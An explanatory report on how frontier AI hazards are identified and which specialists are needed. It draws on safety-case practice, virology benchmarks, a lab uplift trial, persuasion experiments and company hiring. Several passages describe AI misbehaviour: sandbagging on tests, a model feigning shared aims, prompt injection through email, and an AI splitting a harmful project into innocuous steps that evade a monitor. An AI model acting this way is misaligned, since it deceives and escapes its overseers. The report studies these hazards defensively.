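# Assembling expertise to identify AI hazards across biology, cybersecurity, machine learning and society

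## What is hazard identification for a frontier AI model, and why can no single team do it?

Hazard identification is the systematic search for things that could cause harm, along with their causes and possible consequences, before anyone judges how likely the harm is. Engineers have long done this for chemical plants, oil platforms and aircraft. AI companies and government institutes now attempt it for frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, answer questions about laboratory science, operate other computer programs and hold long conversations with people. Identifying how they could contribute to harm therefore requires knowledge of biology, computer security, machine learning and human behaviour, and hardly anyone knows all four fields well.

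### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies ISO's definitions to AI. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. ISO's broader term, "risk source", covers any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. This includes things that are not dangerous in themselves, such as poor data or confusion over who has the authority to decide.

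The two terms are hard to separate for AI models. A model's skill at finding software flaws can protect people or harm them, depending largely on who has access and what tools they connect. So it is more useful to let "hazard" cover a model's capability, its behaviour or a way of deploying it. Deployment tends to get the least attention. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and deal less systematically with access and context.

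*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition of risk from safety engineering, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Hazard identification comes before estimating risk. It has to find the hazards and the events they could lead to, and provide enough information about causes and consequences for someone else to make the estimate.

The findings go into a hazard log, or risk register, a maintained list of identified hazards. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also show the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods, and what changed between versions. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis*, a procedure for military projects, the log starts when the project begins and is updated with the results of each later analysis. Writing all this down is useful because staff move on and recollections change,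 according to *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore oil and gas safety regulator.

Each entry also needs an owner, the named person or team that must investigate the hazard and answer for its treatment. ISO defines a risk owner as having both accountability and authority, a definition that IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* reproduces for the drilling industry. A junior analyst who answers for a hazard but cannot order a test or delay a release does not own it in this sense. According to Feakins and colleagues, the owner also makes the uncomfortable final decision of whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

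### Why a missed hazard escapes the later steps

Risk management has five stages. In planning, an organisation sets the scope of the work and decides how much risk it will accept. Identification produces the list of hazards. In analysis, specialists estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each hazard would be. Evaluation compares those estimates with the limits set in planning, and mitigation reduces the risks that exceed them. Monitoring and review continue throughout.

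Hazard identification produces a list, and every later stage works from it. If a hazard is missing, nobody estimates its likelihood, compares it with a limit, or designs and tests a safeguard for it. An omission is harder to correct than a later error because it leaves no entry to dispute. If an analyst rates a hazard as far less likely than it is, the figure and the reasoning behind it stay in the log, where a colleague can challenge them.

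Some defences, such as access limits and good monitoring, can stop misuse that nobody foresaw. Hazard identification is also repeated, so a missing hazard can be added to the list after an incident. But an organisation that relies on incidents finds hazards only after they have caused harm. People may also mistake a hazard's absence from an old study for evidence that it doesn't exist. NOPSEMA warns operators against this inference because the earlier search may have been inadequate, someone may have screened out a hazard on a wrong assumption, or the facility may have changed since.

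Hazards can also be excluded before the search starts, when someone decides what counts as one. Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards an objective that differs from what they meant. Safety engineers would call that a hazard. Yet some work on AI safety covers only catastrophes, which one prominent framework puts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That leaves open whether a misspecified goal counts as a hazard only if it could do that much harm, and who decides. A psychologist who worries that a model flatters its users and slowly makes some of them worse off could find her concern ruled out of scope before anyone asked for her opinion. Concentrating on the worst outcomes may well be the right use of scarce time, but it also determines whose hazards get onto the list, so the choice would be better made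 with people from the excluded fields.

### A chemical plant and a general-purpose model

The standard methods for finding hazards were developed for systems that people had designed part by part. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a US federal rule published in the eCFR, requires employers who handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to compile information about them and the process before the hazard analysis begins. This includes the chemicals' toxicity and reactivity, the effects of mixing them by accident, the largest quantity the employer intends to keep, the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and diagrams of the piping and instruments. A team then looks for hazards, and at least one of its members must have experience of that particular process.

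The team can use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They choose a section of the plant and a parameter, such as the flow through a pipe, and apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to identify possible deviations. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. This works because the design specifies what the flow should be, so everyone knows what counts as "more" or "less".

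A frontier AI model has no such number. Its developers choose the data, architecture and training objectives, then test the finished model to find out what it can do. These tests may understate its abilities because, as Ziosi and colleagues note in their review, developers sometimes run them with less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Many important harms also emerge only after other firms have built the model into products and deployed them at scale. Those firms may retrain the model for their own purposes, which changes the boundaries of the system under study. For these reasons, Ziosi and colleagues find that general-purpose models are hard to assess with methods made for bounded, predictable systems.

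NVIDIA, the chip maker, identifies hazards differently for frontier models than for other models. It keeps a repository of hazards built from consultations, market data and databases of past AI incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that this approach is suitable where a model has a well-defined set of capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, NVIDIA carried out a separate risk analysis and checked the result against the research literature. The resulting list includes offensive cyber operations, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination at scale, and no single profession could assess all four.

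Plants and AI models differ in degree here. Plants also surprise their engineers, and NOPSEMA warns that any recorded accident is just one of a vast range that could have happened. But a plant changes slowly enough for a fixed routine to work. Under the eCFR rule, the employer reviews significant changes before making them and redoes the hazard analysis at least every five years. AI models go through several generations in that time.

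### Safety cases and the claim that nothing important is missing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Since 2024, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, have also taken an interest in them.

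*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches what an early safety case might look like for a model that many people use in an open-ended way. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempted to. Supporting that claim is a list of capability red lines, each with evidence that the model has not crossed it. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not defend it as sound. Even if the evidence were perfect, the model would be safe only if there were no other route to serious harm, and testing against the existing red lines cannot show that. The worked example in Feakins and colleagues has the same gap. Their top-level goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and beneath it are two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that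 only appears to share its developers' aims. They chose these two as examples, and a real safety case would have to explain why there were no others.

The risk from a model is roughly the risk from the hazards on the list plus the risk from the hazards missing from it. Safeguards and tests for particular hazards reduce only the first part. The second part depends on how good the search for hazards was, which depends on who did the searching.

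In a hypothetical example, a model has a 50 per cent chance of carrying a serious biological hazard. If the hazard exists, a team with an experienced virologist has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, and a team without one has a 10 per cent chance. Both teams search and report, possibly in identical words, that they found nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the hazard exists falls to about 17 per cent after the first team's search (0.5 × 0.2, divided by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), but only to about 47 per cent after the second team's (0.5 × 0.9, divided by 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5).

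A reader of a safety case needs to know who looked for hazards and how, as well as what they found. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that without a systematic method nobody can be highly certain of having found every significant risk, and notes that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no such method. That seems right, though a method does not supply knowledge. A guideword such as "more" prompts a team to ask what more of something would do, but someone on the team still has to know the answer. No team will remove all doubt, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that some will typically remain even where most of a safety case has very good support.

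### One example: a model gets better at long tasks

Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessor at planning and carrying out tasks that take hundreds of steps over several days. This looks like a product improvement, but it also raises questions that are common with real models.

A biologist would start with what holds people up in a laboratory. Often they have the facts they need but can't get through the weeks of ordering, scheduling and repeating failed steps. She would want to know whether the model gets an untrained person through that work or only produces a plan that looks sound but fails in practice. She is asking about uplift, the usual term for how much more a person can accomplish with the model than without it.

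A specialist in computer intrusion would think about labour, because breaking into a well-defended network takes patience and skilled attackers have limited time. The specialist would ask how long the model can pursue an objective without guidance and whether, when something blocks its way, it stops and reports or looks for a way round.

The machine-learning researcher would ask where the improvement came from. If training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, it may also have rewarded getting past obstacles the developers had put there on purpose. She would also doubt that tests on short tasks show much about how the model behaves four hundred steps into a long one.

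A social scientist would study the people using the model, asking when they stop checking its work and what they hand over to it once they have stopped. Someone who reads every line the model produces in a ten-minute task will probably not do so for a three-day task.

Each specialist would ask these good questions without any help from the others. But suppose that someone uses the model for a harmful project, or that the model itself has drifted from its instructions. The project breaks down into small pieces: a search of the literature, an order for equipment, a request for access to a computer system, a few polite emails. Each piece looks ordinary to the specialist in that field. The biologist expects the human supervisor to notice an odd pattern of orders. The intrusion specialist counts on automatic monitoring. The machine-learning researcher knows that the monitor examines one stretch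 of activity at a time, and relies on the supervisor for the rest. The social scientist knows that the supervisor stopped reading on the first afternoon, but assumes the monitor will catch anything serious. Each assumption is reasonable given what that specialist knows, but together they mean that nobody is watching the project as a whole.

Once a model has split a long project into innocent-looking steps, who or what can still recognise what the steps add up to? None of the four specialists would ask this question alone, and a well-read generalist might ask it but could not answer it. The biologist and the intrusion specialist have to describe what the harmful whole would look like, the machine-learning researcher has to explain how much of it the monitor can detect, and the social scientist has to find out what supervisors actually check.

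This is a hazard between fields, meaning one whose causes or steps lie in two or more specialist fields, so that specialists in any one field would not see all of it. Four separate logs could each contain a sensible entry about long tasks without revealing the hazard. Someone would find it only by comparing the assumptions in the four entries, which is a good reason to record assumptions. NOPSEMA advises offshore operators who divide a facility into sections for study to cover the boundaries between sections specifically, and to bring work groups together, because their interaction may expose hazards that no single group would notice.

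Anyone trying to identify the hazards of a frontier AI model therefore has two problems. The first is getting virologists, intrusion specialists, machine-learning researchers and social scientists to examine the model, whether as employees or as outsiders. The second is combining their knowledge, so that when one specialist takes something false for granted, a colleague who knows it is false can correct it.

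## Which specialists are needed, and what does each see that the others miss?

The specialists fall into four groups: biosecurity and chemistry, offensive cybersecurity, machine learning, and social science. Each group is made up of smaller professions, and people in one often know little about the work of another. A company could therefore hire someone from each group and still have nobody able to recognise a hazard involving bacteria, or one involving teenagers.

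Researchers have measured only a few of the mistakes each group makes about the others, mostly in biology. The rest are inferred from each field's training and work.

### Biosecurity and chemistry

A biosecurity specialist knows the steps from an idea to a biological attack and where people get stuck. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research institute, describes getting information out of a model as one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Someone who knows those barriers can tell which of a model's answers would lower one. A biologist may well worry more about advice on why an experiment keeps failing, which looks harmless to a programmer, than about a fluent paragraph on a dangerous virus, which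 looks alarming to a programmer even if it is in every textbook.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how a repurposed drug-discovery model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. A chemist would want to know how many of them anyone could make, which the list alone doesn't show.

The risk also depends on who is asking the AI for help. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while their lack of practical skill still holds them back. Insiders at a laboratory can get past checks that would stop an outsider. States gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. Judging such differences takes someone who has studied weapons programmes or extremist groups, which most laboratory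 biologists have not.

Virologists and bacteriologists also have different expertise. Viruses reproduce only inside living cells, while many bacteria grow on their own, so the two professions run into different problems in the lab and know different treatments. The UK's AI Security Institute lists them separately among the staff of its Chem Bio team. Toxicologists and epidemiologists add further knowledge of their own. Nuclear and radiological weapons are usually grouped with chemical and biological ones, but assessing them requires physicists and engineers.

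Biologists tend to overestimate how fixed a machine learning model is. They judge it by its answers to well-put questions, as they would a reference book, although the same model may do much better next month with different tools. They can also rely too heavily on the difficulty of hands-on work as a barrier. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* describes the physical side of laboratory practice as hard to automate, but raises the question of whether AI-assisted training and standardised methods might erode that barrier. A biologist who doesn't follow those developments could keep relying on it even if it weakens.

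### Offensive cybersecurity

Offensive cybersecurity is the work of breaking into computer systems, normally with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. People who do it know how several minor flaws can add up to a serious one, and which defences slow an attacker down. So they can judge whether a model's skill at finding software flaws would help an attacker much if that attacker already has good tools.

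Intrusion specialists are also the most likely to notice hazards in how a company connects a model to other systems. An assistant that reads a user's email can follow instructions hidden in a message, an attack known as prompt injection. A psychologist studying the same assistant would probably not think of incoming mail as a way to attack it. Intrusion specialists are also quick to doubt that a test environment is as closed as its builders believe, whereas colleagues from other fields usually take the builders' word for it.

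Some of the habits cybersecurity specialists bring from their own field can mislead them in others. A programmer's correction to a software flaw works the same way in every copy, but training a model to refuse a request only makes refusal more likely, and a differently worded request may still get through. A laboratory procedure can work for one person and fail for another, so someone used to code that runs the same everywhere may overestimate how much a set of instructions would help a beginner. Intrusion specialists also look for an attacker, so they may miss harms that don't involve one, such as a chatbot gradually making a lonely person more isolated.

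A vulnerability researcher may spend months looking for one unknown flaw in one program. A penetration tester breaks into company networks, often by exploiting well-known kinds of mistakes, and an incident responder works out afterwards what intruders did. None of them necessarily understands a power station's control systems, which also require knowledge of how the physical equipment will behave. Attacking AI models has become a specialty too, and experience with network intrusion is little help with it because much of the work is finding the right words.

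### Machine learning, including interpretability

Machine-learning researchers know how training shapes a model's behaviour and how far to trust a test result. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Machine-learning researchers can recognise this hazard, which undermines every other specialist's work. If a model sandbagged on a virology test, the virologist marking it would see only wrong answers and conclude that the model knew little virology. The AI Security Institute has a team working on such problems, including written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer.

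Interpretability is the study of the computations a model performs between a question and its answer. Chan and colleagues see a growing role for it in checking whether developers have removed a hazardous capability. Removal can fail, as it did with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, but other researchers trained the model further, and their version showed modest ability on a task involving a human virus. Even a perfect list of sequences to exclude would not have prevented this, and a machine-learning researcher would know that further training can restore an excluded ability. That researcher would still need a biologist to draw up the list and judge whether the new ability was dangerous. Interpretability researchers also need someone who knows the subject to say what a pattern inside a model corresponds to.

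The most common mistake among machine-learning researchers is probably to treat a benchmark score, a model's result on a standard test, as a measure of what people will manage to do with the model. These researchers are skilled users who know when to distrust an answer and how to rephrase a question, and they can easily forget that most people don't.

People who train models, people who test them and people who study their internals often work in separate teams. Elicitation, or getting a model to perform at its best with suitable tools and instructions, is a separate skill. The software around a model can make it more capable and can also bring out help that the model would withhold without it, as Chan and colleagues note. A researcher who has never built such software could mistakenly report that a model lacks a capability.

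### Social science

Social scientists study how people use a model and how it affects them. They can recognise harm that involves no attacker and no malfunction, such as users following bad personal advice, becoming attached to a chatbot, or hearing too often that they are right. They also know how easily a researcher can be wrong about such effects. People who turn to a chatbot for company may have been lonelier to begin with, so simply comparing them with people who don't use one reveals little about the chatbot's effect.

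A persuasion researcher measures how far the average opinion moves in a large sample, while a clinician can recognise one patient who is losing touch with reality. Suppose a model seriously damaged the mental health of one user in 10,000. An experiment with 7,000 participants would have about an even chance of including no such person (0.9999^7000 ≈ 0.50), and if it did include one, that case would barely change the average. At the same rate, the model would harm 10,000 people among 100 million users. Other hazards need a human-factors researcher, who knows how pilots and plant operators come to rely too much on automation, or a specialist in child development.

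Researchers within one sub-specialty can disagree about where the hazard is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on personalisation. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a large 2025 study led by Kobi Hackenburg found only small effects and pointed to the amount of factual content instead. A company that consulted only one of these groups could test the wrong feature.

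Social scientists tend to treat a model as fixed, but a developer can change how it behaves with a few lines of instructions and may replace it before the experiment is published. The participants in social scientists' experiments are also mostly ordinary people using a product as intended, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would do. Guerra's team at RAND tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that removing the safeguards was cheap and easy.

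### What virologists put into a test

The Virology Capabilities Test gives some idea of how narrow expertise is. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports one model's test results, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. eWeek describes the questions as important for competent laboratory work, hard enough to need deep knowledge, validated by other experts, and illustrated with images of real laboratory situations. However, 107 of the 279 questions in the version used for Beam are text only.

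Virologists answering questions in their own specialties, with internet access, got 22.1 per cent right on average. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and, according to eWeek, did better than 94 per cent of the virologists. Chan and colleagues report the same two averages. The experts scored similarly on Beam's text-only questions, at 21.1 per cent.

The average virologist missed nearly four in five questions that other virologists had written about the same specialty. Some of the low score must come from the questions being hard by design. The answers probably don't just record their writers' personal habits, because a model's answers matched them twice as often as fellow specialists' did. More likely, practical knowledge in virology is scattered among people who have each worked with particular methods and viruses. If so, a company that hires one good virologist gets only a small part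 of what virologists know.

The scores also give a reason to use models alongside specialists. But virologists had to write the questions and agree on the answers before anyone could know that o3 was doing well. A high score also doesn't establish that a model could help someone through a whole laboratory project, which had to be tested with people working in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial that needed several kinds of expertise

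*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with almost no guidance.

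The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who had access to models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Probably no single field could have run this trial. Biologists had to choose tasks that resembled the real work and decide what counted as success. People who understood the models had to pick strong ones, switch off the safety classifiers (filters that might have blocked answers), and train participants to use the models. Otherwise, a poor result might have reflected refusals or clumsy questions. Experimental designers had to keep the comparison fair. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups, and the staff who assessed samples did not know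 which group each came from. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the design and weighed the risks of publishing the results. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its chemical and biological team calls for a similar mix of expertise, including experimental design.

The trial could have missed a real effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants with models did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent), a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added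 that analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

Some of the most useful results are about the people as much as the biology. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. A virology benchmark, in which experts write the questions and the model answers alone, would not have shown any of this.

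Models may help beginners more with work on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They also cite a later analysis arguing that trials like Hong's understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people think. The 5.2 per cent figure is also for models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

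### Specialists as forecasters

The completion rates surprised the trial's planners. Based on expert advice and pilot tests, they had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish the core sequence. They had also expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the unaided beginners managed it.

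Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) to predict them. The virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 30 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would succeed, while the superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell in between. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, although the order was the same in more than three-quarters of the study's simulated resamples.

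The virologists predicted AI's relative effect more accurately than the superforecasters did. Their two figures imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' figures imply that it would double. The virologists were closer to both the raw result and the pooled estimate of about 1.4, though this comparison is rough because a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's view. Their large error was about how well beginners would do at all. People who have worked in a laboratory for twenty years may have forgotten how hard it was at the start, and someone who teaches first-year practical classes might have made a better guess.

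Biologists misjudged the models in an earlier survey, from 2025, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

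Most participants thought that models would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare o3 with virologists on the test, and found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports the same result. The generalists were just as wrong about the date. Someone with access to the models and the test could have answered this question by running the test, so no forecast was needed.

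Taken at face value, the experts' estimates meant that the risk had already risen fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. Another response is to decide that a test models pass so early must be a weaker sign of danger than it seemed. Choosing between these responses takes a virologist who knows what the questions demand and a machine-learning researcher who knows how models come to answer them. Neither risk estimate can be checked in the way that the forecast of when models would pass the test was.

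The experts were probably more useful on safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A team that looked only at the model would have missed the screening of DNA orders and customers. These estimates are still only opinions, but they help a hazard team decide where to look.

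### Measuring persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from social science. Its four experiments compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, across 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

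To find strong opponents, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and hired professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in moving opinions (percentage points) |
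|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this coaching did not help them significantly. Slowing the AI to the debaters' pace and limiting it to messages of about 50 words closed the gap. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

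Much of the hazard from persuasive AI seems to come from the length and speed of its replies, which are deployment choices that a product designer could change. Recording this in a hazard log is more useful than recording only that AI is persuasive. A virologist or an intrusion specialist would have had no reason to test reply length or speed.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

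But the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who rated their opinions a second time, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A team that measured opinions only at the end of the chat would have greatly overestimated the lasting hazard. Repeated conversations might have a larger lasting effect, but the experiments did not test this.

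The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, mostly about policy. A clinician would want to know about someone in distress who talks to the same chatbot every night, and she can't learn that from these experiments.

### Specialist and generalist red teamers

Red teaming, in which people make structured attempts to get a model or its safeguards to fail, could directly test what specialists add. Specialists and generalists could attack the same model for the same number of hours and then compare their findings. Searches of the research literature turned up no such study. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by who took part, separating expert red teamers from subject experts, but the exercises had different models and aims, so they cannot show which group finds more.

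Indirect evidence suggests that specialists matter for judging attacks as well as for making them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early study in which paid members of the public attacked language models. Some of their attacks took expert knowledge to evaluate, and the researchers were not sure that the evaluators had it. Someone who doesn't know chemistry can persuade a model to write out a chemical procedure without knowing whether it would work. If they report a procedure that wouldn't work, they raise a false alarm. It is worse if they fail to report a correct and dangerous answer because it looks dull.

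*Organization Matters* (2025) holds that manual red teaming takes both knowledge of the subject and an understanding of how to probe models for unexpected behaviour. A virologist who accepts a model's first refusal, for example, will find little. Few people have both skills, so the obvious solution is to pair subject experts with people who know how to probe models. Such pairings seem to be rare. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people about their red teaming. None of them had worked on it with an expert from outside computer science, although a few had done so on other projects.

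Specialists also bring their own interests. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its choice of outside experts had introduced biases and probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks. A teenager may try things with a chatbot that no professional would think of, and *Reality Check* (2025) recommends red teaming by the general public as a complement, to widen the range of risks a test covers.

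It would be difficult to design a fair comparison of teams with and without a given specialist. Counting findings would favour whoever reports many trivial ones, and weighing them by seriousness requires specialist judges, who may rate hazards in their own field more highly. Until someone runs such a comparison, any estimate of how likely a team is to find a biological hazard, with or without a virologist, is a guess.

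## How do AI companies obtain these specialists?

AI companies employ specialists, contract outside organisations to assess models, pay individual experts for short pieces of work, and consult advisory councils. OpenAI does all four. For biology alone, it has advertised for staff, worked with an outside biosecurity organisation and convened a panel of experts. The specialists differ in how much of the company's work they see and how freely they can choose what to examine.

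### Employment

In March 2026 Anthropic was recruiting a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" to help train its Claude models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). OpenAI had a similar job.

Another 2026 vacancy, OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, requires at least eight years of technical experience with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. The specialist shapes the test questions, decides what counts as success, checks the quality of other people's reports and briefs the company's leaders. The job also includes running a "bio bounty", in which outside researchers attempt set challenge questions and can win awards.

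Eight years of CBRN experience could mean working with viruses or with nerve agents, and few people have done both. It is therefore important that the advertised job also includes finding outside experts who would improve OpenAI's view of these risks. Because a company's staff help choose its outside experts, gaps in the staff's knowledge can carry over to those experts.

Employees can watch a model develop, question the colleagues who trained it, and return to a finding months later, but they are less independent than outside evaluators. The OpenAI job pays between $158,400 and $320,000 plus equity, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out equity in the company for anyone who evaluates it independently. An employee who wants to delay a release may have to oppose her manager and act against her own financial interest.

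It is hard to tell from outside how the companies divide hazards among their teams. OpenAI's biosafety specialist belongs to Intelligence and Investigations, which looks for abuse, and must work with Preparedness (which deals with severe risks), Safety Systems, Policy and Legal to act on a finding. Anthropic's explosives expert has a policy post. At Google DeepMind, Dawn Bloxwich's team reviews and investigates suspicious activity across the company's models, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026. None of the three companies appears to publish a full account of which team is responsible for catastrophic risk, security or effects on society. Job titles are a poor guide, since much the same expertise belongs to an investigations team at one company and a policy role at another.

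### Contracts with assessor organisations

Third-party assessors are outside organisations that test a model or review its developer's methods, and they tend to specialise. METR, a nonprofit, studies what models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with assessors including METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, as well as the British and American government institutes. It gave assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) and the versions it was considering for release.

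OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides this kind of work into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing.

Independent assessors apply their own methods and reach their own conclusions about a particular ability. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Biology and cybersecurity assessors tried the model with and without its safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's abilities. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can reveal deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

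In a methodology review, the company runs the experiments and outside assessors criticise them. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. To find out how dangerous a malicious person could make the model, OpenAI's researchers retrained it to be as harmful as they could in areas such as biology and hacking. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat that. Over several weeks, assessors read the results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This approach uses scarce experts efficiently and leaves a record of disagreement that outsiders can check. However, because reviewers start from experiments somebody else designed, they can spot a flawed test more easily than a missing one.

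In expert probing, specialists work through their own scenarios from start to finish, using a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel to score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Experts' own scenarios can reveal help that a fixed set of questions would miss. But the scores depend partly on how much experts think novices can do, and virologists badly overestimated this when they forecast the results of the laboratory trial described earlier.

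Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts it has released, confidential information includes the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt lifts most of these restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on model versions already available to the public. OpenAI offers every assessor money or free use of its models, though some decline. This compensation never depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor that wants another contract still has a reason to avoid conflict.

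Testing before a release also suits some fields better than others. Jasper Götting, who leads AI research at SecureBio, told the Financial Times that a jump in a model's hacking ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically require slow and expensive laboratory experiments. A few weeks with an early model may be enough for an intrusion specialist, but a biologist may have time to do little more than ask it questions.

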